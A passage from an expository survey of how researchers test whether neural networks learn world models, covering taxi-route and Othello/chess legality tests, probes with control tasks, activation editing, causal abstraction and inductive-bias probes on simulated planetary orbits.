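The random-walks model tells different states apart almost perfectly but treats the same state differently half the time. One reason may be that it is a transformer, like the other models here and most language models. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that a transformer doesn't need to compress its history into a compact summary of the present state, because it can look back at every earlier token. It can then treat the same corner differently depending on the route that led there.

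The random-walks model's compression score depends on the threshold. It rises from 0.50 at 1 percent to 0.79 at one in 10,000 and 0.99 at one in a million. But at one in a million, so many continuations count as allowed that the model's distinction recall falls to 0.11. No threshold the researchers tried gave good scores on both tests, so the failure is real, but the 0.50 doesn't measure how much of the map is missing.

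Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 routes from a model and traced each one through the real intersections. When a route made an impossible turn, their program added a street, choosing the one that let the route continue longest. The added streets had to be short (half a mile at most in the main version), and no intersection could have more than four exits. Even so, the map for the random-walks model was a tangle, with streets labelled north-west that ran east and streets that could exist only as flyovers.

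To test whether a few slips in an otherwise good map could produce the same tangle, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, at the model's own error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, which rules out random slips. But the model could still have the right map and track its position on it incorrectly. It would then continue from the wrong corner, and the program would have to add a nonexistent street to connect the route.

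### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two Othello models that other researchers had already probed for a representation of the board. One was trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. Both nearly always made legal moves. The random-games model scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the championship model scored 0.00 and 0.27. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one move in ten with another legal move, the random-games model still completed 97 percent of its games without an illegal move, compared with 5 percent for the championship model.

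Random play seems to teach the rules better because it includes bad moves. Champions avoid these, so distinguishing foolish moves from illegal ones does little to improve a model's predictions of their play. The compression score is also a little unfair to the model trained on champions' games. Two openings that reach the same board may come from players with different styles, so a model that predicts people well could correctly predict different replies. The test that replaces moves avoids this problem because it counts only illegal play.

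Eight language models were also tested, on puzzles about three people in three seats. A state here is the set of seatings that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating, but it scored 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. The best compression score was 0.53, from a Qwen model. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can solve puzzles reliably without treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

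### Searching for an illegal move

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) test a weaker requirement and search harder for violations. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence, even if it doesn't allow all the legal moves. They chose this goal because theorists have shown that learning a complete set of rules from examples alone is impossible in general, but learning to produce only valid sequences is possible under reasonable assumptions. One illegal move after a legal sequence disproves soundness, and the test doesn't require choosing a probability threshold.

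To find counterexamples in chess, they had a program play White against the model. The program always moves legally. In its strongest version it tries each legal move a after the game so far, s, and gives it the score

score(a) = the largest P(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b

where P(b | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to reply b. It then plays the move with the highest score, which is the one that brings the model closest to an illegal reply.

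Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on six sets of games, from 500,000 to 16 million games each, and started 1,000 games against each model from openings in its training data. None of the models was sound. The clearest case is a model trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games, which made legal moves 99.86 percent of the time on unseen games. If its errors were randomly distributed, about 7 percent of games in which it made fifty moves would contain an error. The strongest adversary forced an error in 97 percent of games. Random legal moves by White forced one in 67 percent, and the harsher detour method from the taxi study, which picks the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, did so in only 52 percent. A weak search can therefore make a model look much more reliable than it is.

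"Error" also includes wrongly declaring the game over, which is how the adversary won about half of the games against this model. This breaks the rules, but it is a different mistake from an illegal move such as moving a piece that isn't there.

When games began from a familiar opening, the adversary succeeded much less often against models trained on large sets of good games. Against one that had learned from 16 million human games, it succeeded less than 40 percent of the time. But when Balogh and Jelasity began with 20 random legal moves instead, it succeeded 67 percent of the time, and with 60 random moves, 86 percent. The model had done better from the familiar opening mostly because its own strong moves kept the game in positions similar to those in its training data.

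Other failures may have less to do with chess. Many of the models failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models lack a representation of the board that doesn't depend on the game's length. But these models also number each place in a sequence, and they had never trained on the higher numbers. Models with a different numbering scheme could make legal moves beyond that point, which suggests that the numbering was at least part of the cause.

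Passing this test would not prove much either. On the line of five positions, a model that starts with R and then always reverses the walker's last step is sound, because the walker can always step back. Yet the model keeps no record of the walker's position. It would fail the compression test, because "R R L" and "R L R" both end at 2, but the model outputs R after the first and L after the second.

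### What a failed test leaves open

All of these tests require knowing which continuations are legal. The compression and distinction scores also need a finite set of states and deterministic rules, while the adversarial search can handle more complicated rules as long as a program can check each move. Planetary motion fits these tests badly because positions and velocities vary continuously and every measurement has some error, so hardly any next position is strictly illegal. For a new protein, nobody knows the full rules. Vafa and colleagues suspect that the core idea, that the same state should have the same future, will carry over to such cases, but they leave that to later work.

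Even where the rules are known, a low score does not show what the model learned instead. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internal activations of the random-walks taxi model. In all 146 pairs of routes studied from the compression test, including the 94 that had failed, the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct intersection. The model therefore represented the two routes as ending at the same place, although a failed compression test seems to imply that it did not.

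The failures arose later, when the sampled continuations became long rides far from their destination, which the training data almost never contained. There the internal signal for the current intersection weakened, and the model sometimes moved as if it were somewhere else. Beckmann and colleagues confirmed this by moving the destination further away while keeping the two opening routes the same. Compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still gave the right intersection at the end of both routes in 99.8 percent of cases. When they strengthened the correct signal after every move, compression on the original test rose from 0.52 to 0.69, a clear improvement that still left many failures.

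They also tested the remedy that Teoh and colleagues propose, which trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In two networks of the same size trained on random walks, it raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.56. A gain this small is about what one would expect if most of the failures come from the network losing track of its position on long rides, rather than from treating two routes to the same corner as different.

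Both models had failed the compression test, but they had different problems. Beckmann and colleagues could read the current intersection from the random-walks model with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections, but for only 12.7 percent in the shortest-paths model. The random-walks model had an accurate map but sometimes tracked its position on the map incorrectly, while the shortest-paths model had at best a poor map.

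## Reading a model's internal state and changing it

Beckmann and colleagues could read the current intersection from the taxi model's activations, even for routes that had failed the compression test. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small predictor that takes a network's activations as input and outputs a quantity they already know. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, and an activation intervention tests whether the network uses it.

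### Training a probe

The best-studied case is a network that predicts moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a disc may change colour several times, the list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not the current colour of each disc.

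In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on such lists. Each move was a number identifying one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and the input included no information about how the squares fit together. After training on 20 million random games, the model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers left out every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

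They then ran the network on many games and recorded its activations after each move. At each of the network's eight layers, these form a list x of 512 numbers. The researchers paired each list with the true board and trained a probe to label every square as black, white or empty. For one square, the simplest probe is linear:

scores = W·x

W is a table of 3 × 512 adjustable weights. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the probe picks the label with the highest score. Training changes W but not the network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained their probes on 80 percent of the recorded cases and counted errors on the other 20 percent.

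The linear probe did badly, mislabelling 20 percent of squares even at its best layer. It mislabelled 27 percent on an untrained network with random parameters, and always answering "empty" would mislabel 47 percent. The untrained network is a useful comparison because even random arithmetic preserves some information about the moves.

A slightly more complicated probe did much better. It computes an intermediate list of numbers, replaces the negative ones with zero, and takes weighted sums of the result. Its error fell to 1.7 percent on the trained network but stayed above 25 percent on the untrained one. On a network trained on championship games, its best error was 9.4 percent. That fits the behavioural tests by Vafa and colleagues, in which the championship model also did far worse than the one trained on random games.

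### How much of the work the probe does

A flexible probe can solve a task by itself. If a network only passed on the list of moves, a large enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from the list. Its accuracy would then show what the probe had learned, but little about the network.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control task, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

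| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One intermediate layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One intermediate layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it memorises meaningless tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that a probe on the first layer can more easily identify the word and look up its usual tag.

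Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels, and that its score therefore reflects only what the probe itself learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which reads the property by prompting the language model, reached 74 percent on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper gave evidence to the contrary. Selectivity therefore seems more reliable for flagging a problem with a particular probe than for measuring what information a network encodes.

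The control also has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the success and failure labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A probe for a planet's distance from its star would need a similar control if every training orbit began at the point of closest approach, because the probe could then partly predict the distance from the number of steps.

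### Editing the board inside the network

Even a selective probe may find information that the network doesn't use. In their definition of a world model, Li and colleagues warn that this can easily happen when a network has many activations, because some weighted sum of them will probably match a simple fact about the world.

The Othello researchers tested for use by editing the board. Suppose that a square holds a white disc and they want the network to proceed as if it were black. They measure how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, call this loss L, and change the activations to reduce it:

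x′ = x − α·∂L/∂x

Here α sets the size of each step. The procedure is the same as training a probe, except that it changes the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed. Editing a single layer has little lasting effect, because later layers also use activations that still encode the old board. Editing five consecutive layers worked best.

The researchers then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If the edited board had eight legal moves, they took the network's eight top-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. On 1,000 boards that legal play can produce, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The unreachable boards are the stronger test because the network cannot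 have memorised what follows them.

### Mine and yours

The linear probe had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6 percent accuracy, while one for colours never got above about 75 percent.

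The size of the difference makes sense because a linear probe can add but not multiply. If we write +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's, and +1 for black's turn and −1 for white's, the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe therefore cannot recover the colour even if the network represents both numbers. Because the rules of Othello are the same for both players, "mine" and "yours" are also more convenient labels for predicting legal moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported the same coding and found that a linear probe worked even on a network with only one layer.

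With the right labels, editing became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors.

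Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron that holds r², the square of the distance between two bodies. A researcher might call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of r², the quantity that Newton's law uses. Similarly, if a probe fails to find forces or ellipse parameters in an orbit model, the model may just store the information in another form, as Lagrange's version of mechanics does.

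The internal board doesn't explain everything the Othello network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the complete board. Edits to the board in these late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The network probably uses both the board and some shortcuts, and later rule-by-rule analyses found brittle heuristics in it.

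These experiments are several years old, and the network was small even then. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probing methods to language models trained on Othello games and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board. Much of the debate is now about what a successful edit proves.

### Swapping activations between two runs

An edit is most informative when the researcher has said beforehand exactly what it should do. Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework for such predictions. It defines when a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a complicated network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start with a map τ that translates the network's numbers into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for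 every input x and every intervention i,

τ(network run on x with i) = algorithm run on τ(x) with τ(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), this agreement does not establish where the network represents each variable. To establish that, researchers also have to assign each variable a separate block of the network.

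Researchers usually test the condition with interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy some activations from the source run into the base run. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

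Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂

h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It is right for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, then checks whether both are 1. We can test whether h₁ plays the role of V₁.

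Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the algorithm, copying V₁ from the source changes it from 0 to 1. V₂ is already 1, so the output becomes "true". In the network, the base run gives h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, and the source run gives h₁ = 0.60. Copying h₁ from the source makes the sum 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false", so the proposed match is wrong.

The network does contain both variables, but each is spread over two neurons. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back gives

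y₁ = 0.94·h₁ + 0.34·h₂

y₂ = −0.34·h₁ + 0.94·h₂

which are simply x₁ and x₂. Swapping y₁ turns the base's (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotated forward again, this becomes h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true", as the algorithm requires. After the rotation, the swap agrees with the algorithm for all 16 combinations of base and source. But the naive swap of h₁ also agrees for 15 of them, so a high score can hide a wrong match.

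In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find it with a method called distributed alignment search. The method keeps the network's parameters fixed and trains only the rotation until swaps in the rotated activations give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

They tried it on a network that takes two pairs of objects and reports whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. The search aligned this algorithm perfectly with the network's first layer, while the best alignment with unrotated neurons was 73 percent. Another algorithm stores the first object and does everything else in one final step. Its alignment stayed near 50 percent, the level of chance, so the method can rule out an algorithm even if it would solve the task perfectly.

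A perfect score can still be misleading. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as "A man is in a car" follows from "A man is in a taxi". They found a part of the activations that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But that part split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, each of which identified one of the words, so the network had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them.

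### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a worse problem, in which an edit has exactly the predicted effect although the network does not normally use what the researcher edited. A network with three activations is enough to show how. It takes in a number x, such as the mass of a star, and sets

a = x, b = 0, c = x

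output = 2b + c

The network's output depends on c. It ignores a, and b never changes.

Suppose that a search proposes the direction halfway between a and b. A probe along this direction reads x perfectly, because a + b = x. An interchange intervention works too. Let the base be x = 3, with activations (3, 0, 3), and the source x = 5, with activations (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the proposed direction raises a + b from 3 to 5 by adding 1 to both a and b. The activations become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2·1 + 3 = 5, as if the network had read the mass from this direction.

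The edit worked because it combined a disconnected activation, which carries the information, with a dormant one, which can affect the output but normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues argue that large networks are likely to contain such combinations because there are so many directions to combine.

In the example, b is always 0 in normal operation, so setting it to 1 puts the network in a state it never normally reaches. Researchers can measure whether their edits do this, and they can repeat an edit without changing the disconnected part. Here the change to b accounts for the whole effect, even though b carries no information about x. The critique is disputed, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites two published counterarguments.

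More recent work has found the problem in searches that use linear maps somewhat less constrained than rotations. In one case from *Parasite Features* (2026), such a map made the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this error, but on harder tasks they failed to find any meaningful representations.

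### A map that can match anything

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map and under certain conditions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The main conditions are that the activations at each layer still identify the input, that every possible output can be produced by some setting of each layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

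A sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from the activations, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs and store it in a separate slot. When a researcher swaps the value in that slot and runs the map backwards, the map can return whichever activations make the network give the required answer.

A network could predict undisturbed orbits using only fitted ellipses, and Newton's law gives the same predictions for those orbits. If the conditions hold, an unrestricted map would therefore "find" Newton's law inside the network, as well as the ellipses.

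The experiments went further than the theorem by producing matches with networks that could not do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible map reached more than 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The two smallest models never learned to do this, and the untrained ones could not do it. Yet flexible maps aligned the untrained models of every size perfectly with an algorithm that solves the task.

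Conclusions about where a network stores a variable also did not hold with flexible maps. With rotations, the algorithm that compares two pairs matched the first layer well and the third layer badly, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but it matched every layer almost perfectly when the maps were flexible.

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, with no guarantee that a program could learn the map from limited data. But this is only a partial defence, because the maps they learned for untrained networks still did well on cases held out from training.

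Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues had tested their rotations, which are linear, on untrained networks. Accuracy was no better than chance in small networks but rose when the layers were much larger than the input. The restriction has some support from real models, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, so a linear search could miss a real one. Choosing a type of map means assuming something about how networks store information, and a successful swap can't justify that assumption by itself.

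The most useful reply comes from Sutter and colleagues' own results, in which simpler and simpler maps were enough to match the largest Pythia model they tested as it learned the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. It therefore makes sense to use the same map on a trained and an untrained network and report how complicated the map had to be, much as Hewitt and Liang proposed for probes. Researchers still haven't agreed on how to weigh a simpler map against a more accurate one.

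### Steering models of physical systems

Researchers have recently applied these methods to models of physical systems, though their standards of evidence vary. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) tried to edit a video model's internal representation of an object's direction of motion. The researchers took videos of motion in eight directions and pushed the activations towards 90 degrees. The direction read by a separate probe was on average 83 degrees from that target before the edit, more than 50 after edits along one to five dimensions of the activations, and 12 after edits along 20. The model evidently spreads the direction of motion over many dimensions, so editing only a few leaves most of the old information in place.

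That check shows what a second probe reads but doesn't show what the model would predict. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) has the same gap. It shifted the VideoMAE model's representation of physical plausibility in both directions, but left turning the edited activations into video for later work.

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) did look at the video. The researchers used three video generators to produce clips of a rolling ball and kept only the random seeds for which it rolled left. They then reran those seeds while pushing the activations in a probe's "right" direction. In all three generators, this reversed the ball more often than a text prompt for rightward motion did. Pushing in the "left" direction, as a control, never reversed it. This is good evidence that the generators use the direction the probe found. But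 whether the ball rolls left or right was the simplest quantity for which the researchers could find a usable direction, and a generator can get it right without a law of motion.

Physics foundation models, which train on simulations of many kinds of system, offer a richer target. *Physics Steering* (2025) worked with one called Walrus. The researchers ran it on simulations that showed some physical feature and on others that lacked it, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference:

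direction = (average with the feature) − (average without it)

They added this direction to the activations while the model made a new prediction, and report that doing so gives causal control over physical concepts, even across different kinds of system. The method is simple and needs no trained probe. However, the two groups of simulations may differ in more than the chosen feature, in which case the subtraction includes those differences too.

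Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, set a more demanding test, based on the conservation of energy. A pendulum without friction keeps the same energy throughout its motion, while a pendulum released from higher up has more. Bao trained DreamerV3, a standard world model from research on robots and games, on nothing but video of such a pendulum. He then searched its activations for any quantity C that behaves in the same way, with the lowest value of

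(average variance of C within a trajectory) / (total variance of C)

This ratio is 0 for a quantity that is constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. The search covered polynomials with 1,819 possible terms and used no measurements of angle, speed or energy. In three separately trained models, the quantity it found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the pendulum's true energy.

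That number alone would prove little, because the same search on six untrained models gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91. Bao also trained three models on a pendulum with friction, which has no such constant. For these models, the correlation was below 0.1, and the quantity varied about 2,400 times as much within a trajectory. The search evidently doesn't produce a conserved quantity where the physics has none.

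He then tested whether the quantity mattered for prediction. DreamerV3 can continue a video by itself, feeding each predicted state into the next step. When it does, C drifts away from its starting value C₀, although it ought to stay constant. Bao corrected the internal state z at every step:

z′ = z − α·(C(z) − C₀)·∇C / |∇C|²

The gradient ∇C points in the direction in which C increases fastest, so with α = 0.4, the strongest setting, each correction removes roughly 40 percent of the drift. Over 50 predicted frames, these corrections reduced the error by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 percent in the three models. For comparison, holding random polynomials constant in the same way increased the error by a median of 54 percent. The correction made almost no difference to the models trained with friction.

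The gain is small, and Bao measured it on the same trajectories he had used to find C. In one of the three models, the gain may not be specific to energy, since 7 of the 20 random constraints also reduced the error, one of them by 22 percent. Still, the experiment comes closer to testing physics than making a ball roll the other way does, because it tests a relation between angle and speed that should hold throughout the motion. The model had apparently learned that relation from video, but its own predictions did not follow it. Every video showed the same pendulum, so the result doesn't show whether the quantity would change correctly with a shorter rod or weaker gravity.

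## Testing what a model assumes when it learns a new task

Probes and edits examine a network after training. Another approach is to train it a little more, on a new task with few examples, and see what it predicts for cases it hasn't seen. The examples can't determine the answer in every other case, so a learner has to prefer some answers to others. Researchers call this preference its inductive bias. Suppose two students are given the forces on a hundred planets and have to estimate the force on one more. A student who thinks about distance and mass will base the estimate on planets at a similar distance from a similar star. If the other student thinks about where the planets appear on the page, they will use different planets and get a different answer from the same examples.

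In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes in the last section, it doesn't read activations. The researcher first postulates a world model by specifying which state each input leads to, then makes up many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and compares that copy's predictions on other inputs. If the network organises its inputs by state, two inputs that lead to the same state should get the same prediction, whatever the made-up output is. The test can check a candidate world model but can't discover one, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

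### Same state, same answer

The simplest version has a finite number of states and yes-or-no outputs. Write φ(x) for the state that input x leads to, and m_d(x) for the network's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset d. With P for the share of pairs of inputs, averaged over all the datasets, the two scores are

R-IB = P[ m_d(x) = m_d(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m_d(x) = m_d(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

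R-IB measures whether the network respects the state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes one state from another.

The walker on a line gives a small example. The sequences "R" and "R R L" both end at position 2, while "R R" and "R L R R" both end at 3. There are four ways to give two positions a yes-or-no output, so let there be one dataset for each. Suppose that a fine-tuned model makes these predictions:

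| Output for position 2 | Output for position 3 | "R" | "R R L" | "R R" | "R L R R" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only mistake is in the second row, where "R R" gets the output that belongs to position 2. Two pairs of sequences end in the same place, which makes eight comparisons over the four datasets. The predictions agree in seven of them, so R-IB = 7/8 = 0.875. Four pairs end in different places, which makes sixteen comparisons. The predictions agree in none of the four in the first row, two of the four in the second row, and all eight in the last two rows, so D-IB = 1 − 10/16 = 0.375.

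The D-IB score of 0.375 should be compared with 0.5, the score a perfect learner would get, because two positions get the same output half the time by chance. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect. In this example, the rescaled scores are 2 × 0.875 − 1 and 2 × 0.375, which both equal 0.75.

Neither score means much without the other. After rescaling, a model that guesses at random scores 0 on R-IB and 1 on D-IB, because its answers are no more alike across states than expected by chance. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB.

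### Comparing the model with an oracle

Hardly any two planets are ever in exactly the same state, so the orbit experiment needs a version that works by degrees. For two inputs, it measures how well the prediction for one can be turned into the prediction for the other:

I(x, x′) = − min over h of the average over d of loss( h(m_d(x)), m_d(x′) )

The loss is the size of the error, and h is any function from a set the researcher chooses in advance. For orbits, Vafa and colleagues used an h that leaves the prediction unchanged and took the squared difference as the loss. I is then 0 for two inputs that always get the same prediction and becomes more negative as their predictions differ more.

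To find out how alike the predictions ought to be, they fit an oracle to the same small datasets. An oracle is a comparison model that gets the true state as its input in place of the sequence of positions. If I* is the same measure worked out for the oracle, the network's inductive bias at level s is

IB(s) = the average of I(x, x′) over pairs with I*(x, x′) close to s

If a network extrapolates from the state in the same way as the oracle, IB(s) = s at every level. The comparison depends on how the oracle generalises, so Vafa and colleagues tried both a linear model and a small neural network as the oracle and got similar results.

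### Ten million solar systems

For the main experiment, the researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had between half and five times the Sun's mass. Half of the sequences gave the planets' positions every week and the other half every six months, with a token at the start of each sequence to show the interval. The researchers converted the positions into tokens, 20 billion in all, using a grid with 7,000 steps per coordinate, each about two million kilometres wide.

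A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position from these sequences. On new systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation in the true positions. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet doesn't move.

The simulation left out the planets' pulls on one another and placed each planet on its path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a position on an ellipse at a given time. All the training data therefore follow Kepler's rules exactly, with one constant per star linking the sizes of orbits to their periods, and nothing in the training favoured Newton's law over those rules. But a planet's position and velocity matter under both, so it was still reasonable to expect the network to learn most of the state.

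The researchers then made 100 synthetic datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output was a randomly weighted sum of the six numbers that described the state: the planet's relative position and velocity, and the two masses. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and found little sign that it extrapolated from the state. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

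### Five formulas from one network

Randomly weighted sums are an artificial target, so Vafa and colleagues also tried a quantity physicists care about. They fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points, but its predictions were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. To make the test easier, they included two labelled moments from each test system in the training data and used only the 5,000 test moments whose states most resembled the labelled ones. They drew five random samples of 1,000 predictions, called each one a galaxy, and ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the numbers. Here r is the distance between the two bodies, and m₁ and m₂ are their masses.

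| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁·m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search recovered Newton's law from an oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search works when the predictions follow the law. For each new case, the oracle found the two labelled cases with the most similar true states and used their forces. It contained no law of gravity, so a model could pass this test with a lookup table, as long as it looked cases up by their true state.

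The five formulas show that the network fails to use Newton's law, but they don't seem to support the conclusion by Vafa and colleagues that it extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five galaxies were random draws from the same pool of test cases. If the predictions had followed any short formula, even a wrong one, the five searches should have found roughly the same formula. Instead the formulas differ, and three of them don't even include the distance. More likely, the predictions follow no short formula, and the search fitted their errors differently each time.

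### The missing mass

A more basic problem with asking for the force is that it depends on the planet's own mass, which a light planet's orbit doesn't reveal. In the simulation, planets' masses ranged from a ten-millionth of the Sun's to a thousandth, so the forces on two planets with identical paths could differ by a factor of 10,000. The force on a planet in an unfamiliar system is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the planet's positions and the usual assumptions don't determine it. The oracle avoided this problem because it received both masses. The synthetic datasets have the same flaw to some degree, because the planet's mass is one of the six numbers in the state.

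However, the objection doesn't apply to the forces in our solar system. Vafa and colleagues divided each planet's forces by the largest one in its sequence, which cancels both masses. The result is a vector of length (r_min/r)² that points towards the Sun, where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun in the sequence. Positions are enough to calculate this vector, but the network still did badly.

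For the sizes of forces, the two labels per test system are meant to fill the gap. Within one system only r changes, so a single known force F₀ at a distance r₀ fixes all the others:

F = F₀ · r₀² / r²

This makes the answer recoverable in principle. But the labels were in the fine-tuning data, not in the network's input, so the network had a harder task than the oracle. It had to store a constant for each of a thousand systems in its parameters and later recognise which system it was given.

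A further experiment meets the objection more directly. The researchers trained another network on ten million systems of just two bodies, each with a mass between 0.0001 and 0.01 times the Sun's, and measured positions from the pair's centre of mass. Now neither mass is negligible, and the motion of the two bodies reveals both:

r₁/r₂ = m₂/m₁

m₁ + m₂ = 4π²·a³ / (G·T²)

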